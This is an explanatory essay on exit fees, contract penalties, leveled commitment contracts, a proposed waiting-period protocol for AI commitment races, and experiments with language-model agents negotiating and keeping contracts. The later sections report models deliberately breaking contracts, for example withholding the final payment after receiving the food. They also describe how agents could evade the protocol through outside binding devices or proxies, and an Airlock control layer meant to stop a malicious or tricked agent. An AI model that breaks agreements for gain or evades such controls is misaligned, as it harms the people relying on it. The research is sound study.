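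Expectation damages would also let the sale in the first example go ahead, because a buyer who learned before the supplier's outlay that the item was worth only 20 would owe just the supplier's lost profit of 15. The supplier would gain 15 in either case. The buyer would gain 25 if the item was worth 100 and lose 15 if not, an average gain of 5. After the outlay, the damages would rise to the full price of 75, so the buyer could not force the price down by threatening to leave.

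### Objections to efficient breach

Critics such as the philosopher Seana Shiffrin and the legal scholar Daniel Friedmann object that a promise to deliver is not a promise to deliver or pay. On this view, a seller who breaks the promise does wrong even if damages compensate the buyer, and the law should not encourage the breach. The theory also rewards the wrong party. If the seller had delivered the goods for $10, the buyer might have resold them for $13 and kept the extra dollar. Some critics would therefore make the seller hand over what it gained by breaking its word.

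These objections are much weaker if the contract lets a party leave for a fee. That party has promised either to perform or to pay, so paying the fee keeps the promise. Daniel Markovits and Alan Schwartz have argued that experienced businesses already understand their promises this way, which Shiffrin and Klass dispute. Writing the fee into a contract settles the question for the parties to it.

Klass adds that hardly any economically minded scholar would still defend the simple theory. A seller rarely knows what the buyer would lose, lawsuits are expensive, and courts tend to award too little. The goods could also reach the third party even if the seller had no right to leave the contract by paying damages, because the seller could negotiate a release with the buyer. Which approach works better depends on whether it costs more to measure the buyer's loss or to agree on a price.

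Full damages can also make the buyer careless. In Klass's example, the buyer can save $40 by spending $200 on equipment early, but the $200 is wasted if the seller leaves. If the chance of that is 20%, buying early loses $8 on average (0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $200 = −$8). The buyer does it anyway, because damages would cover the $200. A fixed exit fee gives the buyer a reason to be careful, because the buyer receives the same sum however much it has spent. But a fee set too low leaves even sensible spending unprotected.

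### Why a court may refuse to enforce a penalty

Parties can agree in advance how much one must pay for breaking the contract, but English courts will not enforce the sum if it is a penalty. Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption, in the leading judgment of the 2015 case, called this rule "an ancient, haphazardly constructed edifice". The rule grew out of bonds in which a person promised to pay a large sum unless they did something, such as repay a debt. The courts eventually limited the creditor to the actual loss, with interest and costs.

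Talal El Makdessi and a partner sold 47.4% of their Middle Eastern advertising group for up to $147.5 million, payable in stages, and promised not to compete with the group. If Makdessi broke this promise, he would lose later payments of up to about $44 million, and the buyer could make him sell his remaining shares at a price that excluded the group's goodwill. He kept helping a rival firm without pay.

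The court upheld both clauses. Under its test, a clause is a penalty if it imposes a detriment on the party in breach "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" the other side has in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation. Much of the group's value depended on the sellers' relationships with clients, and the two judges thought no court could work out how much less it was worth without their loyalty. They also presumed that well-advised parties of similar strength know best what is reasonable. (Strictly, they treated the lost payments as an adjustment to the price, which the penalty rule does not cover.)

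A motorist lost a similar argument in a case the court decided at the same time. Mondaq's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi* reports that an £85 parking charge was not a penalty, because it kept spaces free for shoppers and paid for running the car park. The rule still applies in some cases. In an appeal from Jamaica, a seller of land could not keep a 25% deposit when the customary deposit was 10%.

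If a clause is a penalty, an English court ignores it and awards ordinary damages. Elsewhere a judge may reduce the sum instead. The Council of Europe recommended this approach in 1978 for sums that are "manifestly excessive".

The rule protects people who agree to ruinous terms, but it also limits how firmly they can bind themselves. Klass mentions the American judge Richard Posner's argument that a new firm can show it is reliable by agreeing to a penalty. Suppose a reliable firm fails on 1 order in 100, an unreliable one fails on 1 in 5, and each order brings a profit of $100. Promising to pay $1,000 for each failure would cost the reliable firm an average of $10 an order and the unreliable one $200, so only the reliable firm could afford the promise. If courts refuse to enforce the payment, both firms can promise it, and customers can't use the promise to tell them apart.

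English law allows exit fees more freely because the penalty rule applies only to a breach. If a contract requires a firm to deliver and charges it £1 million for failing to, a court can review the sum, but normally it cannot if the contract lets the firm choose between delivering and paying. Judges look at the substance of the arrangement, so relabelling a penalty as a fee may not avoid the rule.

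In 2012, Australia's highest court extended its rule against penalties to some charges that do not depend on a breach. The UK Supreme Court declined to do the same, partly because it would put many ordinary terms in doubt, such as fees for repaying a loan early.

### A price and two penalties

The computer scientists Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser designed contracts with exit fees for software agents that trade on behalf of different owners. They proposed the idea in the 1990s, in papers including *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (1996). Their *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001) gives a full analysis. A leveled commitment contract sets a price for the work and a decommitment penalty for each side, which that side pays the other to be released. Either side can leave freely if its penalty is zero, but a very high penalty makes the contract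 binding in practice.

With a penalty, an agent can leave without proving anything. The agents could instead list every event that should release them, but their owners may not foresee all the events, and the list grows very quickly when combinations matter. An agent may also be the only one to see an event and have a reason to lie about it, like a photographer who claims to have a stomach ache.

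In the model, a buyer wants a task done and a supplier can do it. They agree on a price *P*, a penalty *a* for the buyer and a penalty *b* for the supplier. Each then receives an outside offer. The buyer learns the lowest price *x* at which someone else would do the task, and the supplier learns the highest price *y* that someone else would pay for its time. Neither sees the other's offer, but both know how likely each possible offer is. The two offers are independent, and both agents care only about their average gain in money.

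If each agent ignored the other's plans, the buyer would leave if *x* + *a* were less than *P*, and the supplier would leave if *y* − *b* were more than *P*. But an agent may gain by waiting, because if the other side leaves first, the agent is free, pays nothing and collects a penalty.

Suppose the supplier must decide first. If it leaves, the buyer has no reason to pay for a release it already has. If it stays, the buyer follows the simple rule and leaves with some probability *q*. The supplier therefore compares two amounts:

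- By leaving, it gets *y* − *b*.
- By staying, it gets *q*(*y* + *a*) + (1 − *q*)*P* on average.

The supplier therefore leaves only if *y* is greater than *P* + (*b* + *qa*)/(1 − *q*). This threshold is never lower than the simple rule's *P* + *b*, and it rises as the buyer becomes more likely to leave.

### An example with numbers

Sandholm and Lesser describe a case where the buyer's outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the supplier's outside offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 110. Without a contract, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the supplier expects to earn 55. No binding contract can suit both, because the buyer would refuse any price above 50 and the supplier would refuse any price below 55.

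Suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the supplier. If the supplier stays, the buyer leaves when its outside price is below 22.5, so *q* is 0.225. Under the simple rule, the supplier would leave for any offer above 72.5, but the formula raises this threshold to about 87. With an offer of 80, for example, the supplier would get 60 by leaving and an average of about 65 by staying, since it would have a 22.5% chance of getting 110 and would otherwise get 52.5.

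Even so, both sides gain from the contract. The buyer expects to pay about 45.8 instead of 50, and the supplier expects to earn about 61.7 instead of 55.

Holding back reduces their joint gain, which is what the supplier earns minus what the buyer pays. A binding contract only moves money between them, so its joint gain is zero.

| Arrangement | Average joint gain |
|---|---|
| Binding contract at any price | 0 |
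| No contract | 5.0 |
| Leveled contract, supplier holds back | 15.9 |
| Leveled contract, supplier follows the simple rule | 17.8 |
| They part whenever this raises their joint gain | 20.2 |

Holding back earns the supplier about 0.7 and costs the buyer about 2.6. Under the contract, the two still get most of what they could gain if each knew the other's offer and they always parted at the right time.

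### When exit fees help both sides

Sandholm and Lesser prove that when outside offers have limits, a leveled contract can do at least as well as any binding one, since the agents can set the penalties so high that nobody leaves. A leveled contract can be better for both sides than a binding one if there is any chance that the buyer's outside price will be lower than what the supplier expects to earn elsewhere, or that the supplier's outside offer will be higher than what the buyer expects to pay elsewhere.

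The proof builds a contract much like one with expectation damages. Suppose a binding contract has a price of 50, and the supplier could earn 40 on average elsewhere. The two parties instead raise the price to 51, let the buyer leave by paying 11, and set the supplier's penalty so high that it never leaves. If the buyer leaves, the supplier gets the 11 plus an average of 40 elsewhere, so it averages 51 whether or not the buyer leaves. If the buyer finds an outside price of 20 a quarter of the time and nothing useful otherwise, it pays 20 + 11 = 31 a quarter of the time and 51 the rest, which averages 46. Compared with the binding contract, the supplier gains 1 and the buyer saves 4 on average.

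### Who decides first, and who pays if both leave

The agents can also decide at the same time, without knowing what the other has chosen. If both then leave, the contract may require both to pay or neither. These rules change how good an offer the supplier needs before it will leave. In the example, if it puts the chance of the buyer leaving at 22.5% under every rule, the thresholds are:

| Rule | Supplier leaves for an offer above |
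|---|---|
| Simple rule, ignoring the buyer's plans | 72.5 |
| Simultaneous, both pay if both leave | 78.3 |
| Simultaneous, neither pays if both leave | 81.2 |
| Supplier decides first | 87.0 |

The agent that decides first has the most reason to hold back from leaving. Sandholm and Lesser also state that agents hold back least when neither pays, but their formulas support this only if an agent's own penalty is at least as large as the other side's. Here the supplier's penalty is smaller, so the order is reversed.

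These differences matter less if the agents can choose the terms to fit the rule. *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm and Zhou, 1999) shows that every version produces the same total gain when its price and penalties are optimal for it. The agents can also divide that gain however they like without shrinking it. The result fails if the agents are not risk neutral. An agent that would accept a lower average gain to avoid a large loss may care a great deal about whether it could end up paying a penalty, so the best rule depends on the agents' attitudes to risk.

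For risk-neutral agents, Sandholm and Lesser suggest choosing between sequential and simultaneous decisions by convenience. If both agents would rather leave, deciding in turn leads to one payment, while deciding simultaneously leads to two or none, depending on the rule. Deciding in turn makes play easier to predict, because the second agent doesn't have to guess what the first will do. Simultaneous decisions also need protection against an agent that waits to see what the other does. Each agent can send its decision encrypted and release the key only after receiving the other's message.

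### Many contracts at once

Agents usually have more than one contract. A supplier might accept a job it cannot do alone, look for subcontractors, and pay to leave the contract if it finds none. It can also bid after a rough estimate and do the full calculation only if it wins. Sandholm and Lesser report that Mitsubishi used leveled contracts in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

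One agent's departure can prompt another to leave a different contract, setting off a chain of departures. Agents may even loop, returning to contracts they have just left. Andersson and Sandholm (1998), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts with Myopic and Strategic Agents*, simulated long sequences of contracts to study such problems. They compared selfish agents with agents that maximised the group's total, and myopic agents with agents that looked ahead. They also varied how the penalties were set and how they increased. The related *Leveled commitment contracting among myopic individually rational agents* (1998) stresses that efficiency depends heavily on how the agents decide the penalties.

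Penalties that rise over time can stop agents from repeatedly leaving and re-signing the same contracts. Agents can explore other deals while the penalty is low and become more committed as it rises, which also suits a supplier that spends more as the work goes on. But Sandholm and Lesser report that for myopic agents the penalty must depend at least partly on absolute time. If it depends only on the time since signing, agents can leave, sign the same terms again and pay the low early penalty forever.

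### What a price leaves out

A penalty deters an agent only if the other side can collect it, so it has little effect on an agent close to bankruptcy. A smart contract could hold the penalties as deposits, but this ties up money. In the example, the two agents would have to deposit a total of 50 for a task priced at 52.5.

The agents also have to set the penalty before they know how things will turn out. In another of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a supplier must turn down an offer of 55 to sign a contract at 60, and will have no other offer if the buyer leaves. The buyer's penalty for leaving is 10, so it leaves if it finds a price below 50. The supplier wrongly believes that the buyer cannot find such a price, and expects to earn 60. The buyer finds one half the time, so the supplier earns 35 on average. The supplier's own right to leave would not help, because the offer of 55 is gone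 by the time it learns of its mistake.

Courts can avoid this problem by measuring the loss afterwards. American radio spectrum auctions once did something similar. A bidder who withdrew had to pay the difference if the licence then sold for less, so withdrawing a bid of $10 million would cost $3 million if the next buyer paid $7 million. This fully protected the seller, but the bidder had to withdraw without knowing the cost.

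Neither method works well for losses that people cannot express in money. Makdessi's buyer could at least bargain over what Makdessi's loyalty was worth. It is harder to put a price on losing a secret that protects someone's life, and payment cannot make the secret safe again.

The model also counts only the two agents' gains. If a contractor pays a city to get out of repairing a flood barrier, the fee may cover the city's costs while residents lose their homes. Keeping an agreement can also harm outsiders. Two companies that have agreed to keep prices high have a strong reason to make leaving expensive, although their customers would gain if one of them left.

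Klass quotes a rule from the legal economist Robert Cooter for when to price conduct and when to punish it. Prices work better if officials can measure the harm but don't know how much of the conduct is desirable. Sanctions work better if officials know what people should do but may misjudge the harm when people do otherwise. A price usually suits late delivery. Sanctions suit a ban on landmines, because its members agree that nobody should lay mines but would struggle to say how much each one harms the people who live nearby.

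## A proposed waiting period before AI commitments bind

Exit fees suit parties with a contract, but in a commitment race there may be no contract to leave and nobody to pay. *Boomerang*, a proposal that was public on the online forum LessWrong by July 2023, would add a delay instead. Agents would publish their commitments through a shared system, and none would bind until a fixed time had passed. The proposal was written during a training programme for AI safety researchers and claims only that it would dissolve some commitment races.

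### Two drivers without the protocol

The proposal's main example is a version of the game of chicken. Alice and Bob drive towards each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. If both dare, they die, and each gets −100. A driver who dares while the other swerves gains 10 for looking brave. A driver who swerves loses 20 because going into a shrubbery damages the car's paintwork.

| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
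|---|---|---|
| Alice dares | Alice −100, Bob −100 | Alice 10, Bob −20 |
| Alice swerves | Alice −20, Bob 10 | Alice −20, Bob −20 |

If Alice thinks Bob will dare with probability *p*, daring gives her 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* on average, while swerving gives her −20. She does better by daring if *p* is below 3/11, or about 27%. She can lower *p* by letting Bob see her throw her steering wheel out of the window, because he would rather lose 20 than 100. Bob can do the same, so each hurries to do it first.

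The danger is that news of a commitment takes time to arrive. Suppose Alice throws out her steering wheel one second into the game, and Bob, who hasn't noticed, throws out his a second later. Neither can steer now, so both die.

AI systems could face the same delay. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something they both want. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before either learns that the demands are incompatible.

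### The four rules

The protocol needs a shared system that records when each agent published its commitment. The proposal suggests a blockchain such as Ethereum or a powerful international body.

The first rule keeps every commitment tentative for the same fixed time. The second allows the agent that made the commitment to revert it during that time. The agent sends the system its sealed final decision before the deadline and opens it only afterwards.

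The seal is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a message. Anyone who later sees the message can check it against the hash, but it is practically impossible to work out the message from the hash alone. Since there are only a few likely decisions, an opponent could hash each one and look for a match, so the agent adds random characters to its decision before hashing it. Cryptographers call such methods commitment schemes, and Lin, Pass and Venkitasubramaniam compare them to sealed envelopes in *Concurrent Non-malleable Commitments from Any One-way Function*.

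The third rule lets an agent make its final decision depend on another agent's, but only if its own deadline is later than the other's. Without this order, commitments can refer to each other in circles. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes earlier work by Kalai and colleagues on agents that commit to cooperate if the other does too. Such commitments can sustain cooperation where each agent would otherwise gain by cheating, but there are potentially infinitely many of them, because each can depend on commitments that depend on it.

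A fourth rule makes a limited exception to this order so that the agents can bargain.

### The same game with a waiting period

Suppose the tentative period is one minute and the cars will meet after three minutes. Alice again commits to dare at one second and Bob at two, before he has seen her announcement. This time, each driver can take back the commitment a minute after making it.

By 0:53 Bob knows that Alice was first. He seals the decision "revert if Alice does not". At 0:55 Alice seals a decision to keep her commitment. Her deadline passes at 1:01 and Bob's at 1:02, and then both open their decisions. The system makes Alice's commitment binding and cancels Bob's. He swerves, which gives Alice 10 and Bob −20.

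Bob could instead have sealed an unconditional decision to dare, hoping that Alice would lose her nerve. His two options compare as follows.

| Bob's sealed decision | If Alice keeps her commitment | If Alice reverts |
|---|---|---|
| Dare whatever Alice does | −100 | 10 |
| Revert if Alice does not | −20 | 10 |

The conditional decision is never worse for Bob, and it saves him 80 if Alice stands firm. Alice can't make hers depend on his, because her deadline comes first. But she can expect him to choose the safer option, and she does better to keep her commitment if she thinks the chance that he will dare anyway is below 27%. According to the paper, once everyone expects the later driver to give way, anyone who does otherwise only hurts themselves.

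In a game this simple, Bob could avoid the crash without a waiting period by committing from the start to swerve if he turned out to be second. To do this, he would need to know in advance every commitment Alice might make. In a real negotiation, two commitments may clash in ways neither side foresaw, and the delay gives them time to check for clashes.

Bob needs the minute only to receive the news about Alice. The wait does not have to improve his judgment, so it does not matter that the research on cooling-off periods found only weak evidence that delay improves human decisions. The wait must be longer than the news takes to travel, and short enough to end before the crash. If the cars were going to meet after 50 seconds, neither commitment would bind in time.

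### Bargaining before the deadline

Alice and Bob chose their commitments in the first two seconds, and the result is still poor. Both would be better off if they stopped their cars and Bob then declared Alice the braver driver and paid her 1, which would leave her with 11 and him with −1. But Alice would have to revert first, and Bob could then dare and leave her with −20. The third rule also stops her from making her decision depend on what he does later.

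The fourth rule lets Bob invite Alice to make her decision depend on his later one, and lets her refuse. At 0:37 Bob publishes a new tentative commitment, which becomes final at 1:37, to stop, praise her and pay her if she reverts. Alice seals the decision "revert if Bob keeps his new commitment". At 1:31 Bob seals his decision to keep it. When he opens that decision at 1:39, the system makes his offer binding and cancels Alice's commitment to dare. If he had backed out, her commitment would have stood, and he would have had to swerve and lose 20.

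Alice's right to refuse protects her, because an agent known to be ready to back down invites demands. DiGiovanni makes this point about the two AIs that each want 60%. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if it conflicted with the other's, but the other might exploit this promise by asking for a lot. Each may therefore prefer an unconditional demand.

The right to refuse also lets Alice hold out for more money. Bob would pay anything below 20 to avoid the shrubbery, so she might turn down 1 and wait for a better offer. The paper compares this to repeated ultimatum games. If Alice rejects an offer just before her deadline, Bob may have no time to make another. The paper suggests banning very late offers and requiring a short pause before any refusal, so that both sides know which offer is the last.

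Longer chains are harder to manage because they can loop back on themselves, as when Alice's decision depends on Bob's later one and his depends on something in between. One possible rule is that once Bob has invited Alice to depend on him, he may not depend on anything published between their two commitments. This may not be enough in complicated cases.

### Why the wait is fixed and the decision sealed

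If Alice and Bob could end their waiting periods early, each would do so immediately. They would then race to end the waiting period instead of racing to commit, and could crash in the same way.

Showing the final decision early would have a similar effect. Suppose that at 0:50 Bob could prove to Alice that he had sealed an unconditional decision to dare. She could still revert, and she would, because −20 is better than −100. Bob would gain 10 even though he was second, and each driver would try to be the first to show such a proof. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a final decision before the deadline cancel that commitment, so if Bob shows Alice his decision, she will probably cancel it.

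Even the time at which an agent seals its decision can reveal what it decided. An agent that seals immediately probably does not intend to revert, so agents might race to seal their decisions too. The proposed solution is to accept sealed decisions only after part of the tentative period has passed.

The paper also considers replacing the seal with a random number. The system would publish it at the deadline, and every final decision would have to quote it, so nobody could make a valid decision before then. But once the number was out, Bob might quickly decide to dare, hoping that the news would reach Alice before she decided. To prevent this, the system would have to make Bob wait for Alice, and on a large network where any two commitments might clash, it would have to delay everyone.

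Another problem with sealed decisions is that an owner might never open theirs. The system rejects a commitment if the opened decision does not match the seal, but the rules do not cover silence. If silence also cancelled the commitment, Bob could seal a decision to dare regardless and open it first, and Alice, seeing this, would stay silent and swerve. If silence counted as keeping the commitment, Alice could seal a decision to revert, see that Bob was going to give way, and stay silent to win. In both cases, the last person to open a decision gets an extra choice. Taking a large deposit from anyone who stays silent might solve this.

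### Binding devices outside the system

A commenter on the proposal objected that a commitment someone can revoke is not a commitment, because a commitment's power comes from the other side knowing that nothing can change it. On this view, Alice would do better with a device that binds her immediately than with one that lets Bob talk her out of daring. One reply was that Bob cannot force her to revert. Her deadline comes first and he has every reason to give way, so she would almost always keep her commitment. The power to revoke mainly helps the second driver, who committed only because news of the other driver's commitment arrived late.

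The commenter answered that delaying news of the first driver's move is a major change to the standard game, in which the second driver sees that move and can swerve. The commenter is right about the standard game, but the delay is also why a commitment race is so dangerous between agents that respond sensibly to threats, and DiGiovanni's example relies on the same delay.

The more serious part of the objection is that agents can commit outside the system. While Alice's commitment is still tentative, Bob could disable his own steering and show her. She would revert, and he would get 10 instead of −20. An outside device is therefore worth 30 to him, and he will use one if it costs less than that. If the other users could catch him half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 60 to deter him. Alice can work this out, so she may bind herself that way first, and the original race starts again.

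The author considers this the hardest part of the proposal, and told the commenter that solving it would take "a crazy amount of cooperation". The author hopes that a few of the most important agents would use the system first, and that others would join because everyone else was using it. Agents could also penalise anyone who committed by other means. This is easier when the commitment is definite, like a smart contract, than when someone stakes their reputation on a promise. Punishing others is also a burden, so each agent would rather leave it to the rest.

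Secret commitments may be less of a problem than they seem. In a game of chicken, Bob gains nothing from disabling his steering unless Alice finds out, and she then has a reason to report him. But if Bob is penalized only after the game, Alice must still swerve to survive.

The author recommends adopting the system early, before the agents know which of them will have the advantage. If an agent thinks it is equally likely to be first or second, its expected payoff is −5 with the waiting period alone and 5 with the bargain. Without the system, its expected payoff is −14.5 if there is a 10% chance that both agents commit before seeing each other's move. An agent that already has a faster or more convincing way to commit has less reason to join.

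### Proxies and predictable agents

The proposal also describes a way to cheat. Bob could announce his decision publicly and pay a proxy to add the random characters, seal the decision and submit it in his name. If the proxy is known to be reliable, Alice will believe him, but nobody can use the early announcement to cancel his commitment as long as the proxy keeps the characters secret. The proposal leaves open how to stop this. AI agents might find such proxies easy to obtain, since the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AIs might make credible commitments by, for example, using subagents that must follow auditable instructions.

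Sealing a decision also doesn't hide it if the other side can predict it. One commenter who defended the protocol made an exception for the case where Bob is verifiably "updateless" and so sticks to the plan he chose in advance. If Alice can tell that he plans to dare, she will revert before her deadline without seeing his sealed decision.

Bob may also try to change what Alice believes during the wait. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a related forum post, proposes that agents reconsider a commitment when they learn of a possibility that had never occurred to them. In one example, Alice had not imagined that the other driver might dare no matter what she did. Once she takes this seriously, swerving may be the better plan. But a normal driver who expects her to reason like this can dare just to make her think of it. The post accepts that others can sometimes exploit such an agent, but argues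 that this is better than following a plan based on ignorance.

In the comments on that post, Kokotajlo, who wrote the original essay on commitment races, objected that agents could race to influence what the others become aware of. The reply was that they would only be pointing out things the other agent would have wanted to know from the start. This is less reassuring if the other side chooses which things to point out and when. Under the waiting period, Bob has a minute to convince Alice that there is more than a 27% chance he will dare regardless, and that is all he needs to do.

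### A reputation for ruthlessness

Agents that meet repeatedly may have a reason to ignore the safer option. If Bob dares when he knows that Alice is already committed, he gets −100 instead of −20, so he loses an extra 80. If this makes later opponents swerve even when they committed first, he gains 30 each time and recovers the loss after three such encounters. (In the literal game he would be dead, but an AI system might survive a costly conflict.)

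One option is to make all agents anonymous, which would prevent this but would also stop honest agents from building a good reputation. Another is to erase the identity of any agent that behaves ruthlessly. Others would then suspect every agent with a new identity of having been ruthless before, giving it the reputation the rule was meant to remove.

### Tests of similar ideas

The case for the protocol rests on argument and worked examples. Nobody appears to have built or tried it, with people or AI agents, but economists have studied related arrangements.

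*Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2013) analyses games in which players can revise their planned actions until a deadline, but only at random moments. When one outcome is best for everyone, it is the only equilibrium. In two-player games like chicken, where each side prefers a different outcome, the model also predicts a single result except in special cases. This supports the idea that a period for revision can settle who gives way, though the model lacks the proposal's sealed decisions and its rule about who may depend on whom.

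Caruana and Einav's *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* models players who can change their minds as often as they like but incur a penalty each time. This penalty lets them commit, and with two players and two actions there is again only one equilibrium. Boomerang lets agents revert for free, so no penalty backs a tentative commitment. Charging for reversals would make the commitment more credible during the wait, but it would also be more expensive for Bob to correct his mistake.

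The closest experiment, Avoyan and Ramos's *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment* (2023), involved people whose interests were aligned. They played a game in which everyone does best if all make a high effort, but groups often fail to coordinate on it. Letting players communicate while gradually committing to what they said raised their payoffs more than non-binding talk did. Chicken is harder because Alice and Bob each want the other to give way. Researchers could test the waiting period by having AI agents play Chicken with delayed messages and counting the crashes with and without the protocol. They should also sell the agents a way to bind themselves outside the system, to find the price at which they stop buying it.

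## Whether present contracts between AI agents can be undone

The waiting period is only a proposal, but AI agents already sign contracts in experiments, and companies have written rules for agents that pay for things on people's behalf. Researchers who design contracts for AI agents favour making them harder to break over making them easier to correct, mainly because the agents they test often break their promises. Payment schemes limit in advance what an agent may spend, and leave most refunds to merchants and card companies.

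### A trading game with three kinds of contract

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents cross a board of 16 coloured squares. Each move costs one chip of the colour of the square the player enters. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips. A player who reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and one who doesn't scores nothing. Each player can score 70 by taking the shortest route.

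On some boards, each player needs the other's chips to finish. On others, Red can finish alone but Blue cannot, and Red can still gain by helping. If Red uses its chips for one of Blue's moves and Blue uses its chips for two of Red's, Red scores 75 and Blue scores 65. Otherwise, Red scores 70 and Blue scores 0.

The players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. Without a contract, they failed to keep 32% of them on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small model Qwen3-30B.

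The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. A tile contract lists in code which squares each player will pay for. A program transfers the chips automatically, and a player who owes a chip but has none left scores zero. A natural-language contract consists of the negotiation itself, and an AI judge decides before each move whether the agreement covers it. Under a points contract, a player who finishes gives the other player up to 20 points.

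Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards.

| Contract | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% |
| Points | 0.78 | 62% |
| Natural language | 0.75 | 57% |
| Tile | 0.89 | 79% |

Only the tile contract clearly helped. On boards where Blue depended on Red, it raised Blue's average score by 68% and did not significantly change Red's.

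Natural-language contracts did badly because they usually covered too little, not because of the judge, which made only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both natural-language and tile contracts covered about 1.3 squares per player. Players could cover the rest with further promises during the game, but those with natural-language contracts agreed to half as many as those with tile contracts. When they turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under tile contracts.

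Neither player could amend or cancel a contract once it was in force. Wyse and colleagues leave renegotiation to future work and warn that precise contracts may do worse when the parties can't foresee every outcome. Players with natural-language contracts were already free to add to an inadequate agreement but often treated it as sufficient, which suggests that a right to amend would not be enough by itself.

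No one could strike out an unfair term either. On the boards where Red was stronger, 39% of points contracts gave points to only one side. Even when the players were equally placed, the player who opened the negotiation got about 60% of the points they agreed to transfer.

### Supplier contracts that agents break

The trading game enforced its contracts automatically, but *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep contracts they can break. A customer and a caterer negotiate weekly deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup, then carry out the contract over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. In the most uncertain version, the ingredients for one pizza cost between $4 and $8, and the caterer pays for its full order even if half never arrives.

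The researchers paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol in every combination. The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When costs were certain, the contracts were fairly efficient, but 15% of all contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal. In one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

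Without prompting, the agents never wrote in terms for bad weeks, such as carrying a missed delivery over to the next week or deducting it from the next payment. Shavell argued that contracts have such gaps because a term may cost more to write than it is worth, but an AI agent can write another sentence at almost no cost. When told to include these terms, the agents did, but the contracts hardly became more complete or easier to satisfy.

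To study separately how models carry out a contract, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made contracts and a programmed partner that kept to the contract as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 90% as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the food. This earned it more points, an average of 366 compared with 344 for a program that kept to the contract.

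The rules did not allow the parties to communicate after signing, so they could not renegotiate. A caterer whose costs had risen could either deliver at a loss or break the contract. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then deliberately stopped because losing those payments cost less than buying the ingredients. A human caterer might have asked for a higher price first.

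Renegotiation would probably have prevented only some of the breaches. The models broke easy contracts about as readily as hard ones, and a customer who keeps the money after eating the food isn't correcting a mistake. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed about 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of suppliers'. Some of the remaining supplier breaches may have been errors that a chance to talk would have fixed.

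The instructions also mattered a great deal. The researchers had told the models only to maximise their own gain. When they instead forbade the models to break the contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, and the models' gains fell too.

### Contracts that an agent cannot break

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) try to make breaches impossible instead of unprofitable. Their agent works inside a controlled program called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through approved tools. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will respect the contract whatever happens next. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the action only if the proof is valid.

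The main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit no more than €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Suppose it has already committed €900 and tries to book a €1,200 room. The total would be €2,100, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The same check stops the agent from sending the passport elsewhere if a malicious email tricks it into trying.

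The family also places €300 with the Airlock as the agency's fee. The contract can end in three ways:

- It is void if the conditions for starting it are never met.
- It settles when the agent proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa. The Airlock then pays the €300 without asking the family.
- It terminates if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, and the family gets the €300 back.

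Paying without the family's approval solves the hold-up problem, because the family cannot wait until the trip is arranged and then demand a lower fee. But the family also cannot stop the payment if the contract was badly written. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The agent could book a useless trip, prove that it had met the contract's terms, and collect the fee.

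Their suggested remedy is to have other AI agents translate the clauses into ordinary language before signing and look for absurd results that the contract allows. A contract could presumably also let a party cancel after signing, by making that party's notice one of the grounds for termination. The travel contract has no such ground. Termination also returns only the fee, and the agent has no tool for cancelling hotels it has already booked.

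Preventing a breach matters most when nobody can repair the damage afterwards, as with a leaked passport. A mistaken hotel booking is often easier to correct, so rules designed to protect passports may be needlessly rigid for bookings.

The researchers proved that the contract's constraints hold even if the agent is malicious, as long as the Airlock works, the agent can act only through it, and the tools' descriptions are accurate. They checked the mathematics by computer. They did not test whether people can write contracts that match their intentions, or whether agents can find the proofs in time. They accept that credible commitments can make threats more effective or support harmful cooperation, and suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for some contracts.

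### The comparison nobody has made

Designers have good evidence that unenforced promises between AI agents are unreliable, and some evidence that automatic enforcement helps. Neither experiment compared a fixed contract with one the parties could revise. The trading game instead compared binding contracts with promises that anyone could break.

Researchers could fill this gap by giving the same supplier contract to three groups of agents. One group would have to keep to it, another could change it if both sides agreed, and the third could leave for a fee, as in a leveled commitment contract. Costs would sometimes rise after signing, so researchers could measure how much each rule saved by letting agents correct bad contracts and how much it lost by giving suppliers less reason to invest.

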